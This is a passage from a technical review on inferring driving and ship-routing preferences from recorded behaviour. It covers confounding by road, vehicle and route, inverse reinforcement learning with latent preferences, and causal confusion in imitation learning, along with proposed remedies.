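To look for such shortcuts directly, the researchers used leakage probes. A probe is a separate classifier used to predict the context from a representation, which is the list of numbers a trained network produces when it compresses a clip. If the representation captured only behavior, the probe should do no better than chance. A probe identified the route 347 times as often as chance would from the video representation, and 197 times as often from the representation of the car's signals. The car's signals can identify a route without video because they record the sequence of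 stops, bends and speeds along it.

These multiples are hard to interpret when people have their own routes. Suppose 400 drivers each have ten routes and share none. Random guessing would identify the right route once in 4,000 tries. A model that recognized every driver perfectly but had no information about roads could narrow the choice to ten routes and be right once in ten tries, or 400 times chance. High route leakage could therefore come entirely from recognizing driving style. The stronger evidence against the video model is its collapse on matched pairs and the absence of any measurements of how the person drove from its input.

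The figures for vehicle leakage are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues report two very different ones without explaining the difference. In one place, they report that a probe identified the vehicle from the car's signals at 56 times chance. Elsewhere, they report 2.6 times chance across more than 60 vehicle models and call the representation close to vehicle-agnostic. With 60 equally common models, 56 times chance would be almost perfect identification, while 2.6 times would be about 4 percent accuracy.

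### Taking the road and the car out

One remedy is to subtract what the situation predicts. The researchers fitted a population model that estimates the usual behavior for a given scenario, speed range and vehicle, and kept only the remainder:

residual = observed behavior − behavior expected in that situation and vehicle

Suppose a driver leaves a gap of 1.4 seconds on a road where 1.8 is usual, and 1.9 seconds on another where 2.3 is usual. The raw gaps differ, but the residual is −0.4 seconds both times, as we would expect from a driver who habitually follows closely.

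Scenario, speed range and vehicle together explained between 29 and 60 percent of the variance in simple statistics of behavior. A naive comparison of drivers would have attributed all of that variance to personal style. The variation left after subtracting these effects still identified drivers at four times the chance rate. But subtraction can also remove personal style. Some of the 115 car models have only one driver, so the "usual" behavior for those models may be largely that driver's own.

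Another remedy is adversarial training, which penalizes an encoder when a second network can predict the vehicle from its output. Here it did not reduce vehicle leakage below 2.6 times chance, and it made the representation less useful. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining leakage to the data, in which most people drive one car. When the driver and the car almost always appear together, an encoder cannot remove information about the car without removing information about the driver.

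Choosing better signals removed more information about the vehicle than the invariance training did. A probe could predict the vehicle model from the steering wheel angle at 2.3 times chance, but only at chance from the curvature of the car's actual path. The file format caused a similar problem. The recording devices stored logs in two formats, and which one was available depended partly on the type of car. In a pilot, a probe could tell the formats apart with an AUROC of .607, and vehicle leakage had also risen. After the researchers rebuilt every drive from the same format, the probe's AUROC fell to .500, which is chance.

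However, the best encoder also uses signals that are not vehicle-neutral. The researchers blanked out one group of signals at a time and measured recognition again. AUROC fell from .916 to .908 without path curvature, to .856 without the steering inputs, and to .859 without the pedals. The steering and pedal inputs, which compare worst between cars, thus contributed most to recognizing people. The researchers did not retrain the encoder after each removal, so it might have learned to use the remaining signals better. Still, the result suggests that dropping the steering and pedal inputs would reduce accuracy somewhat, though it does not show how much of the lost accuracy came from the car.

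### Recognizing drivers and predicting them

A representation that captures how someone drives should help predict what they will do next. The researchers trained models to forecast a car's acceleration and path over the next few seconds, with and without a sample of the same person's earlier driving. Adding the sample reduced the error at five seconds by 0.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between training runs. The error fell for 51 percent of drivers, close to the half expected by chance.

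Forecasts of the range of possible movements improved somewhat more clearly, but only after the researchers corrected a mistake in their procedure. At first, each repetition of the experiment used different test drives, and one model appeared to gain 1.16 units of log-likelihood from information about the driver. When they kept the test drives fixed, the same model gained 0.07.

When the researchers gave the forecasting model the output of the encoder that was best at recognizing drivers, the error rose by 0.2 percent. On the dataset's web page, Wang and colleagues write, "Recognizing a driver is not the same as capturing driving style."

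DriveDNA covers only recognition and prediction. It does not fit a reward or train a car to imitate a style, so it does not measure how much harm the remaining leakage would do in a working vehicle. Its drivers are also unusual, since they are concentrated in one region and were keen enough to install an aftermarket driving system.

### One car and one route for everyone

Researchers can assign the road and the car instead of correcting for them afterward. In *100 Drivers, 2200 km* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 100 people drove the same car along the same 22-kilometer route in Changchun, China, with 14.4 kilometers in town and 7.6 on a highway. Each person practiced for 20 minutes, then drove as they usually would for about half an hour, and was free to break the speed limit. *PDB* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) kept the vehicle, the route and the lighting constant.

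This control limits scale and realism. *PDB* has 12 drivers and 451 minutes, less than 1 percent of DriveDNA's recorded time. In Changchun, an expert sat beside the driver and rated them, which may have changed how they drove. The weather still varied from sun to snow because the recordings ran from February to October.

Fixing the route also doesn't settle whether aggressiveness should be measured in absolute terms or relative to the road. The drivers and the expert separately rated the driving on a five-level scale, once for town and once for the highway. Most drivers rated themselves as more aggressive on the highway, but the expert's ratings barely changed. Zhang and colleagues explain that the expert was comparing drivers with one another, whereas the drivers seem to have compared their own highway and town driving. The researchers averaged the ratings to obtain reference labels, which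 therefore mix the two kinds of comparison.

Their best classifier matched these labels with 80 percent consistency using the town driving, with half credit for being one level off. Since 46 of the 100 drivers were at level 3 and 47 were one level away, always answering "level 3" would have scored 69.5 percent. The classifier beat that by only about ten points, even with the car and the route held fixed.

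An earlier analysis of the same 100 drivers shows why a single scale for all roads is risky. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shareable Driving Style Learning and Analysis with a Hierarchical Latent Model*, treated each person as a mixture of calm, normal and aggressive driving. They cut the drives into ten-second fragments, found the three styles from patterns in speed, acceleration and turning, and estimated how much of each style every driver showed. They did this separately for town and highway, with these averages:

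| Style | Speed, town | Speed, highway | Acceleration, town | Acceleration, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 43 km/h | 84 km/h | 0.38 m/s² | 0.18 m/s² |
| Normal | 55 km/h | 97 km/h | 0.59 m/s² | 0.32 m/s² |
| Aggressive | 59 km/h | 106 km/h | 0.80 m/s² | 0.47 m/s² |

Calm highway driving is much faster than aggressive town driving, but even aggressive highway driving involves milder acceleration than normal town driving. A model trained on both roads together could therefore overestimate aggression on highways if it weighted speed most, or underestimate it if it weighted acceleration most. An engineer who checked only for highway scores that were too high would miss the underestimates.

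The separate fits also show that how drivers rank against each other can change with the type of road. Drivers in their fifties were calm in town but aggressive on the highway. A single personal setting for them would be wrong on at least one of the two, even if it were measured relative to other drivers on the same road.

### Labels that depend on the scene

*StyleDrive* accounts for context in the labels, without changing the recordings. It sorts nearly 30,000 real scenes into 11 types, such as lane changes, crosswalks and roundabouts, and sets separate thresholds for each type on measures such as speed, acceleration and distance to other vehicles. A vision-language model also classifies the driving in each scene. A scene is labeled aggressive if either the thresholds or the model indicate aggressive driving, conservative only if both indicate conservative driving, and normal otherwise.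 People review difficult cases.

Unlike DriveDNA's percentiles, this procedure lets the share of each style vary from scene to scene. It labels 37.3 percent of clips aggressive on the internal roads of places such as hotels and hospitals, compared with 6.2 percent on country roads. The labels can therefore reflect real differences between settings, but a model can again improve its guesses by recognizing the setting. The sixfold gap is hard to verify as a real difference in driving because the thresholds also differ between scenes, and the recordings, from a little over 16 drivers, don't identify who was driving in each scene.

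In the benchmark results, a gain from style labels is easy to misread. DiffusionDrive, a driving model, scored 79.33 out of 100 on a measure that combines safety with closeness to the labeled style. A version that also received each scene's style label scored 84.10. When the researchers gave this version the same label in every scene, it still scored 83.04 with "aggressive", 83.52 with "normal" and 83.90 with "conservative". More than three quarters of the improvement therefore remained even with "aggressive", which is the wrong label for most scenes.

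The correct labels may also have revealed part of the answer. They come from the recorded human's speed and acceleration, and the benchmark rewards a model for covering a similar distance to that human. A model told that the driving was aggressive can therefore infer that the car probably went far, even if the label reveals nothing about the driver's taste.

### Whether people want a different style on a different road

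Removing context from a style score makes sense only if the driver's preference stays the same across contexts. How people drive depends on the scene. In *Situation Awareness for Driver-Centric Driving Style Adaptation*, Haselberger, Stuhr and colleagues (2024) used front-camera images to predict how far from the center of the lane a person would drive. They trained a network on more than 16 hours of driving by one person, then fitted its final stage separately to each of five other drivers. The network's typical error was about 7 centimeters, compared with about 27 for fixed styles such as always keeping to the center.

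This approach keeps the context and learns how each person responds to it, whereas DriveDNA's residuals subtract the context. A simpler version sorts scenes into clusters and stores each driver's average position in each cluster. Its error was about 10 centimeters, and it lets a manufacturer inspect or block the car's behavior in particular situations.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from modeling the individual driver, since a model of the average person's response to each scene might also have beaten the fixed styles. The test may also overstate accuracy, because the researchers cut the drives into three-second pieces and assigned these at random to training or testing. A test image could show the same bend as a training image from moments earlier, so a network could score well by recognizing the place.

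What people want as passengers is a separate question, which Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) studied in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, using a moving simulator with a full car cabin. Of 42 participants, 32 finished, and the others stopped because of motion sickness. They rode along a simulated winding rural road in four styles: a passive one with gentle cornering, a "rail" style that kept to the center of the lane, a sportive one that cut corners, and a replay of the participant's own driving, which the researchers had recorded without telling them. Each participant experienced every style in both dry weather and rain, and met oncoming trucks at the same points each time.

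On average, people felt most relaxed with the passive style, followed by rail, the replay and the sportive style. That order was the same in dry weather and rain, with and without oncoming trucks, and on bends and straight stretches, but the gaps between the styles changed. The sportive style's average relaxation score fell from 0.50 in dry weather to 0.06 in rain, while the passive style's fell from 1.46 to 1.19. Oncoming trucks made the sportive style less relaxing but had almost no effect on the passive one, in which the car moved over to give them room.

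Such shifts matter for a reward model even when the order of the styles stays the same, because driving involves balancing comfort against other goals, such as saving time. A sportive maneuver that is worth the discomfort on a dry road may not be worth it in the rain. The stable order describes averages, which can hide individuals who change their minds. It also comes from one rural road, so it doesn't show whether people want different styles in town and on the highway.

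On average, participants rated their satisfaction with a replay of their own driving at 6.96 out of 10, compared with 8.34 for the passive style, and only 18 percent clearly recognized the replay as their own. So even if a model trained on driving logs perfectly separated the driver from the road and the car and faithfully reproduced that person's style, it could give them a ride they like less than a gentler one.

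## Ship tracks in the Arctic: hidden preferences or visible conditions

DriveDNA's best model could still recognize some drivers after the researchers had matched the road and the car. That remaining signal may reflect what a driver wants, or some condition that the matching missed. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) examined the same two explanations for ships, using 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic from July to October of each year from 2016 to 2024. They found that inferring hidden preferences for each ship made a model of how ships choose their routes less accurate. Routes seem to account for much of the apparent difference between ships, but the study leaves more room for hidden preferences than the drop in accuracy alone would suggest.

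### From position reports to choices

Ships broadcast their positions by radio through the Automatic Identification System. The researchers split each ship's positions into voyages and divided the water into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 6.9 kilometers wide. They represented each voyage as a list of cells. At each step, the ship can stay where it is or move to one of up to six neighboring cells.

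Twenty numbers describe the situation at each step. Five give the wind, waves, ice thickness, ice concentration and temperature in that cell for that month. Six give the ship's location and the distance and direction to its destination. The other nine give fixed attributes of the ship, taken from a registry.

This conversion loses information about speed, because a ship that slows down in ice passes through the same cells as one that doesn't. The models therefore predict direction but not speed. Monthly ice figures also miss ice that a captain sees from the bridge, so a detour around it could look like a personal habit.

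### Three models of what ships want

The researchers compared three ways of inferring a reward from the voyages:

- The linear model gives every ship the same reward, a weighted sum of the twenty numbers. It can penalize ice and waves, but it can't make ice count for more when the waves are high.
- The shared nonlinear model also gives every ship the same reward, but computes it with a neural network, so conditions can interact. It uses a version of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which one network learns to tell real moves from a policy's moves while the policy learns to fool it.
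- The latent model uses the same nonlinear design and adds eight numbers per ship, called z, which are supposed to capture that ship's preferences.

A latent variable is a quantity that isn't in the data, so the model has to infer it. Here the latent variable is z, which another network, the encoder, computes from three of a ship's voyages. The reward for an action depends on both z and the situation.

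*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method for demonstrations of different but related tasks, such as traveling to different goals, where z can identify the task. Because a model could ignore z, the method adds a training term that favors rewards whose resulting behavior reveals z. The paper's demonstrations came from distinct tasks by design, but nobody knows in advance whether ships have distinct preferences.

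### How conditions can look like taste

Suppose one ship supplies villages along icy channels and another serves a port on open water. The first ship's tracks wind around the ice, while the second's run straight. The encoder can easily distinguish the two sets of tracks, and the added training term encourages the model to use the difference. An analyst who sees two distinct values of z might conclude that one captain is cautious and the other bold, even if both would have sailed either route the same way. When the "cautious" ship gets a job on open water, the latent model may predict needless detours, whereas a shared reward that takes ice into account would predict a straight course.

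The real ships appeared to have their own styles. A ship's identity explained 33 percent of the variance in five measures of its voyages: straightness, turning, average speed, variation in speed, and time spent loitering. To find the source, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues divided the variance between ships by the variance within each ship's own voyages. A ratio above 1 means that voyages vary more between ships than within a single ship's record. The ratio was 2.47 for average speed, but only 0.38 for turning and 0.14 for straightness. Across all five measures, grouping voyages by route gave a ratio of 2.45, compared with 0.83 for grouping them by ship.

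They then took 330 voyages on 82 routes and subtracted each route's average. The ratio for ships' average speed fell from 3.66 to 0.44, and they concluded that the ship's apparent effect came mainly from its route.

That drop may be partly an artifact, for the same reason as with the DriveDNA car models that had only one driver. These routes had about four voyages each, and if one ship made all four, subtracting the route's average removes that ship's habits too. Subtracting route averages also doesn't test the researchers' explanation that ships slow down in heavy ice. They support that explanation with results from the Gulf of St. Lawrence, which they treat as ice-free and where no grouping had a ratio above 1. The comparison is indirect, because the two regions may differ in more than ice.

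### What the latent variable added

The researchers tested the models on 41 ships that were absent from training. The linear model gave the moves the ships actually made a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 17 percent, compared with 22 percent for the shared nonlinear model and 20 percent for the latent model. Random guessing among the available moves would give 15 percent.

A study that compared only the linear and latent models would have found a 15 percent improvement and might have credited it to hidden preferences. Comparison with the shared nonlinear model shows that the improvement came from the more flexible reward, which raised the typical probability by 30 percent. Adding z then lowered it by 12 percent. When every ship counts equally, regardless of how many moves it made, the gain is 51 percent and the loss is 16.5 percent. The three models ranked in the same order on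 months held out of training.

To check whether z had simply failed to train, the researchers used probes like those in DriveDNA. Changing z while holding the situation and action fixed moved the reward 60 percent as much as changing the situation and action while holding z fixed, so the model was using z. A linear regression on z explained 63 percent of the variance in the nine registry attributes, so much of z repeated information the model already had. The regression did not include route or ice, so it isn't direct evidence that z encoded them.

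In the feature-hiding test, the study's only pre-registered analysis, the researchers removed the nine ship attributes from the inputs and retrained the models. They had hypothesized beforehand that z might make up for the missing information, but it did not. The typical probability rose to 24 percent for the shared nonlinear model and 21 percent for the latent one, leaving the gap about the same. The regression from z to the hidden attributes now explained only 14 percent of their variance. If the researchers fitted and scored the regression on the same 41 ships, even eight random numbers per ship would explain about 20 percent on average.

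The nonlinear models did slightly better without the attributes, so recovering them through a latent variable was unlikely to help much. Hiding the ice data would be a more demanding test. If z helped only when the ice data were missing, that would be good evidence that it was a proxy for ice.

### Why better predictions did not mean better routes

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also used each reward to plan complete routes and to train a new policy from scratch. They measured how closely each planned route matched the real one by the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on either route to the nearest point on the other.

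| Model | Typical probability of the real move | Hausdorff distance, same planner | New policy reaches destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 15% | – | 9% |
| Linear | 17% | 46 km | 17.5% |
| Shared nonlinear | 22% | 947 km | 59% |
| Latent | 20% | 1,030 km | 59% |

The linear model was worst at prediction and at training a new policy, but its planned routes were by far the closest to the real ones. Even so, in the plotted examples these routes followed the right corridor but never reached the destination. The nonlinear rewards produced routes 12 to 14 times too long.

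Prediction is the easiest of these tests because it scores one move at a time, always from a place the real ship reached, so mistakes don't build up. It also reveals little about goals because many rewards can explain the same moves, as with the Pittsburgh taxi routes.

A route planner adds up the reward over up to 512 steps, so small errors accumulate. Suppose crossing a cell should subtract 0.1 points but the learned reward adds 0.1 instead. A ten-cell loop then adds one point when it should subtract one, and the planner can increase its total reward by circling.

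The results of training a new policy also depend on the learning algorithm. With the linear reward, the new policy reached up to 38.5 percent of destinations early in training, then fell to 17.5 percent as it learned that loitering in high-reward cells earned more reward than arriving. The route planner chose poor routes with the nonlinear rewards, but they worked much better for a policy learning by trial and error, so the quality of a reward depends partly on what optimizes it.

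The form of the reward mattered more here than z did. Standard AIRL separates a reward for being in each place from a second term that, according to Rawat and Rust, absorbs effects specific to the training environment. New policies trained only on the reward for place reached 81 percent of destinations. The original code for the latent method predicted 28 percent of moves correctly, more than any other reward model, but new policies trained on its reward reached an average of only 35 percent of destinations, with a standard deviation of 24 points across three runs.

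### When one shared reward fails

If people really want different things, a single reward can be the wrong model. Suppose half of drivers go first at an intersection and half wait. A single reward can match those proportions by making both choices equally attractive, but a car trained on it might start across and then stop halfway, which neither group would do.

In *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, Koev (2026) argues that this is a general problem with mixed driving data. Koev trained simulated drivers to be selfish, considerate or extremely deferential, pooled equal amounts of their driving, and inferred one reward from it. In a small grid world, the resulting policy stopped before the intersection and never crossed. In a more realistic simulator, it reached its destination in 23.6 percent of trials, compared with 70, 54 and 0 percent for the three kinds of driver. Picking one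 of the three at random for each trip would have succeeded about 41 percent of the time.

Koev lets the designer choose a driving style by adding a training term that pulls the inferred reward toward a chosen balance between the car's own progress and its effect on others. With the same mixed data, arrival rates were 55 percent for a selfish target, 46 percent for a considerate one and 1 percent for a deferential one. The designer still has to define progress and social impact by hand. The experiment also doesn't isolate the harm from mixing styles, because the simulated drivers trained on known rewards while the pooled policy trained on an inferred one. Running the same method on one style at a time would show how much of the gap between them comes from the mixture.

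Real differences in preference can also have little effect on prediction scores. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated travelers who preferred either grass or rocks and pooled their journeys. A model with two rewards recovered both preferences. Yet over 50 simulated datasets, it made a whole journey only about 3 percent more probable than a model with one reward did.

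The Arctic researchers ran into the same difficulty when they planted preferences in synthetic voyages, making some ships favor northern cells and others southern ones. At the strongest setting, even a model that received the true styles raised the typical probability by only 3 percent over a shared model that pooled all the ships. When the ships instead habitually favored certain compass directions, the true labels raised it by 14 percent. The latent model still did worse than the shared model, and a classifier trying to identify a ship's style from z was right half the time, no better than chance. These trials used one training run and ten test ships, but they mean that the latent model's failure on real voyages is weak evidence that real ships have no hidden preferences.

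### A test that separates the explanations

A better test needs several ships that have sailed the same routes in similar ice. The model has to choose speed as well as direction, since the real ships differed most in speed. Researchers could infer z from a ship's voyages in open water, then use it to predict that ship's voyages in ice. As a control, they could repeat the prediction with the z of another ship whose sample voyages covered the same route in the same conditions.

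| Comparison | If visible conditions explain the differences | If ships have lasting hidden traits |
|---|---|---|
| Different ships, same route and similar ice | They behave alike | They still differ |
| Ship's own z against no z, in new conditions | No improvement | Better predictions |
| Ship's own z against the other ship's z | Equally good | Own z predicts better |

The right-hand column refers to traits because an unrecorded physical difference, such as a stronger hull, could produce the same results as a captain's preferences. Telling the two apart would require records of the same captain on different ships.

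Before running the test on real voyages, researchers should plant known preferences in synthetic voyages and give a model the true labels to see how much its predictions could improve. If the possible improvement is only a few percent, they could score only the decisions where the preferences lead to different choices, such as where a northern and a southern corridor split. If the latent model then misses the planted preferences, its failure on real ships would not favor either explanation.

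## A cloned driver that brakes when the brake light is on

A dashboard brake light comes on because the driver has braked, unlike road type and sea ice, which are in place before a driver or captain acts. In 2019, de Haan and colleagues used this example to show how causal confusion arises in imitation learning.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes a thought experiment in which two identical neural networks learn to drive by behavioral cloning from images taken inside a car. Network A sees the windshield and the dashboard. Network B gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the expert's recorded actions well, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on.

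Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, and in one minute the driver brakes once, for three seconds, because a pedestrian steps out. The light is still off in the first of those 30 images, because the driver is only just pressing the pedal, and it is on in the other 29. The rule "brake when the light is on" is therefore wrong in only two of the minute's 600 images, when the driver starts braking and when the driver stops braking. But when the network takes over with the light off, it never brakes, even for a pedestrian, because only its own braking would turn the light on.

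The highway correlation in the earlier example holds as long as cars meet the same mix of roads and drivers, but the brake-light correlation stops holding as soon as the network starts driving, even on the streets where the expert drove.

### Better predictions, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues point to three earlier projects, the oldest from 2006, in which driving systems did worse when they also received information about the recent past. None of the researchers on those projects attributed the problem to causal confusion.

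To test the explanation, the researchers added the expert's previous action to the input in five standard tasks: MountainCar (a weak car must climb out of a valley), Hopper (a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action.

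All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But those that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, the network that was given the number predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

These tests added the misleading input on purpose. For a more natural case, the paper reproduces results from Dequan Wang and co-authors, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One version also received the car's recent positions.

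| Input | Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

With history, the network predicted the expert better but drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied widely (± 5.72 with history and ± 2.55 without), so the exact ratio is uncertain. Ordinary overfitting probably doesn't explain this, since it would normally worsen predictions on held-out data too. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the harmful part of the history, because recent positions reveal both the car's speed, which a driver needs, and what the driver just did.

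### Searching for the inputs that matter

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues proposed is to find out which inputs the expert actually used. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, or 16,384 for Hopper's 14 inputs. Training a separate policy for each would take too long, so they trained one network to handle them all. For each training example, the system draws a random subset G, sets the other inputs to zero, and tells the network which ones it has hidden:

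action = f(inputs in G, G)

The result is a single network that can act as if its input included only the pedestrian, only the brake light, or both. The researchers chose among these policies in two ways.

With trial runs, the system picks a subset of the inputs, runs the corresponding policy for a whole episode, and records the total reward. After each episode, a linear regression estimates how much each input adds to the reward, and the system favors the promising inputs in later trials. At the end, it keeps the inputs with positive weights. The method assumes that the inputs' contributions are roughly additive, so for Hopper it estimates 14 weights instead of testing 16,384 subsets.

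With expert queries, the system looks for situations where the policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do. For the car, a good query would describe a pedestrian in the road while the brake light is off. A policy that responds to the pedestrian would brake and one that responds to the light wouldn't, so the expert's answer shows which is right.

Trial runs worked better. In MountainCar and Hopper, they identified the correct inputs within tens of episodes, and the resulting networks performed almost as well as networks that had never received the previous action. For the games, the researchers first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. The method then eliminated the harm caused by the added number in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro.

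Expert queries closed only part of the gap in MountainCar and Hopper and did not help in the games. Where querying helped, it took fewer queries than DAgger, a widely used method in which the imitator acts, an expert labels the situations it reaches, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

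The search also depends on each input standing for one thing. When the researchers rotated MountainCar's inputs so that each number combined causes with the nuisance, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

### Why a fixed log is not enough

Finding the true causes by analyzing the log would take less effort. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar with a standard test of whether an input carries any information about the expert's action beyond what the previous state and action provide.

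| Input | Information about the action | Additional information, given the previous state and action |
|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Second true cause | 0.707 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Previous action (nuisance) | 0.654 bits | 0.027 bits |

Each input predicts the action on its own, but adds almost no predictive information once the past is known. An algorithm relying on this test would classify every input as irrelevant. The test fails because the simulator is deterministic, so the previous state and action already determine the current state. Real traffic is less predictable, but much of what a camera shows can still be predicted from the previous image.

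Interaction creates situations that the log lacks, such as a pedestrian who stays in view for several seconds while the brake light is off. A company that has only recorded trips would need an expert to answer new questions, or a car or simulator for trial runs. Trial runs also require a reward, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary, and a learned reward may itself be causally confused.

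### Knowing that the past action is the problem

Engineers who already know which information misleads the network don't have to search for it. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) focused on the previous action and called the resulting error the copycat problem. It arises when experts tend to repeat their actions and the input reveals what they just did. Covering the dashboard doesn't prevent this error, because two successive images of the road can reveal whether the driver was braking.

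To check whether clones repeat themselves, the researchers tried to predict each action from the previous nine. The clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's for all six simulated robots. For one of them, Hopper, the error in predicting the clone's actions was one-eighth as large. Some clones of HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started moving.

Their remedy is the adversarial training that the DriveDNA researchers tried on vehicle information, except that the second network is trained to recover the previous action from the encoder's summary of recent observations. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove useful information about the current one, since the two are usually similar. The second network therefore also receives the correct current action, so the encoder is penalized only for what its summary reveals about the previous action beyond what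 the current action already reveals. A further penalty limits the total information in the summary.

This works from a fixed log. The table shows average rewards for three of the robots, with their joint positions visible but not their speeds.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one observation | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Cloning, two observations | 293 | 592 | 820 |
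| Two observations, adversarial remedy | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 100 queries | 978 | 701 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

A second observation helped ordinary cloning here, because speed can be estimated from two positions. Deleting the past would have lost that benefit. The remedy kept it and outperformed DAgger with 100 queries on all three robots, though DAgger with 1,000 queries did much better than the remedy on Walker2D.

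Anyone relying on the usual held-out test would have rejected the remedy. On Hopper, the adversary without the additional limit on information raised the error in predicting the expert's actions more than tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.00948, but it also raised the reward from 293 to 683.

The method helps only against a nuisance that engineers have named in advance, and sometimes it helps only a little. On a simulated humanoid, it raised the reward from 565 to 671, while the expert earned 4,963. Wen and colleagues had not yet found a significant improvement with image input, which cars usually rely on.

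### Choosing where each demonstration starts

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to identify the nuisance without expert queries or rewards. The method requires control over how each demonstration begins.

In the middle of a drive, almost everything in view is correlated because the same earlier events affected it. At the first moment, the recording contains no earlier events. If the researchers randomize the car's starting position and speed, observations of the car's state will vary with them, but an indicator of the previous action won't, because the expert hasn't acted yet.

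The algorithm keeps an observed feature if some variable describing the starting state correlates both with that feature and with an action the expert takes soon afterward. Otherwise it hides the feature from the policy. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that, with enough demonstrations, the procedure never hides a feature the expert really used. For this result they assume, among other things, that the expert responds only to information about the underlying state and follows the same rules throughout.

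Tests of the method used two simulated machines, a cart that balances a pole and a two-jointed arm. A colored square or a moving dot in the image revealed the previous action. On the cart, hiding the features the algorithm selected worked nearly as well as covering the square by hand. On the arm, a larger gap remained, probably because the compressed image did not fully separate the dot from useful information.

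An engineer could apply this on a test track by placing the car at random positions and speeds before the expert takes over. This isn't possible with an existing log of everyday trips, because the driver's earlier choices determined where each recording begins.

### Recording where people look

People rarely look at things that don't affect their decisions, so an eye tracker can supply information that the actions lack. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded players' gaze during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They turned the gaze points into a heat map for each image. During training, they penalized the network when its strongest internal activity lay away from where the player had looked, so the trained network doesn't need an eye tracker.

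In 15 games with an on-screen marker of the previous action, GABRIL improved on ordinary cloning by an average of 27.1 percent. The best competing method gained 17.9 percent, and combining the two raised the gain to 32.7 percent. GABRIL also gained 13 percent in the unaltered games, so some of its benefit probably has little to do with the marker.

In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL with the marker still scored lower than ordinary cloning without it. In Qbert, for example, the marker cut ordinary cloning's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and GABRIL raised it only to 5,840.

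In the driving simulator, GABRIL raised the driving score by 8.2 percent on routes from the training data and by 8.5 percent on unseen routes, which had different weather and lighting. The researchers picked ten driving tasks that seemed especially likely to cause confusion, so the gain on ordinary routes could be smaller. They also trained only one model per method, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

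Banayeeanzade and colleagues point out that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem. A network can learn from gaze to ignore a dashboard light or a number in the corner. But a driver has good reason to watch the car ahead, and that car's change in size between images also reveals whether the driver was just braking.

### Letting people point out what matters

A teacher can also state directly what matters. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations that always have a bowl beside the cup. The bowl misleads the robot because the teacher put it there each time, whereas the brake light misleads the cloned driver because braking turns it on.

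Suppose the cup always stands 20 centimeters to the right of the bowl. Every demonstration then fits the rule

target = w · (cup position) + (1 − w) · (bowl position + 20 cm)

for any value of w. With w = 1 the robot uses only the cup, and with w = 0 only the bowl. More demonstrations of the same kind don't narrow the choice. If someone later moves the bowl 30 centimeters to the left, the robot misses the cup by (1 − w) · 30 centimeters.

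In CIVIL, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the important objects and describes the task aloud, for example "pick up the cup". Software finds the marked or named objects in the camera image and blacks out the rest. The robot learns the task from these masked images, and part of its network learns to predict the markers' positions. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the trained robot needs neither markers nor spoken instructions.

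In a simulated task, the robot had to lift a block that stood on the left or right side of the table in every demonstration. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block stood in the middle, while the competing methods succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. Besides information about which object mattered, though, CIVIL had the advantage of extra training images of randomly arranged tables, labeled with the block's position.

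Ten people then taught a real robot arm to place a cup under a coffee machine. They had five minutes per method and gave about eleven ordinary demonstrations, or about nine when they also used markers and speech. Robots trained with CIVIL took the cup to the machine in more than 77 percent of tests, compared with about 40 percent for ordinary cloning. The tests covered only nine arrangements of the table, with three training runs each, and eight of the ten teachers had interacted with robots before.

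Pointing works for objects that a teacher can name and thinks to mention, but someone who drives partly by habit may not be able to list everything they respond to.

### When the log omits what the driver saw

In the examples so far, the recording has included the true cause. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning With Unobserved Confounders*, studied recordings that leave it out. For example, drones that film highways from above capture the positions and speeds of cars but not their tail lights, which the drivers behind them react to.

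A simplified version of their example shows how much this can matter. Traffic ahead is in one of two states, the tail light is on or off, and all four combinations are equally common. One action is right when the two match, and the other is right when they differ. The expert sees both, always chooses correctly and earns a reward of 1. In the drone's recording, the expert seems to choose at random whatever the traffic, so a perfect clone would also choose at random and earn 0.5 on average, even with more footage.

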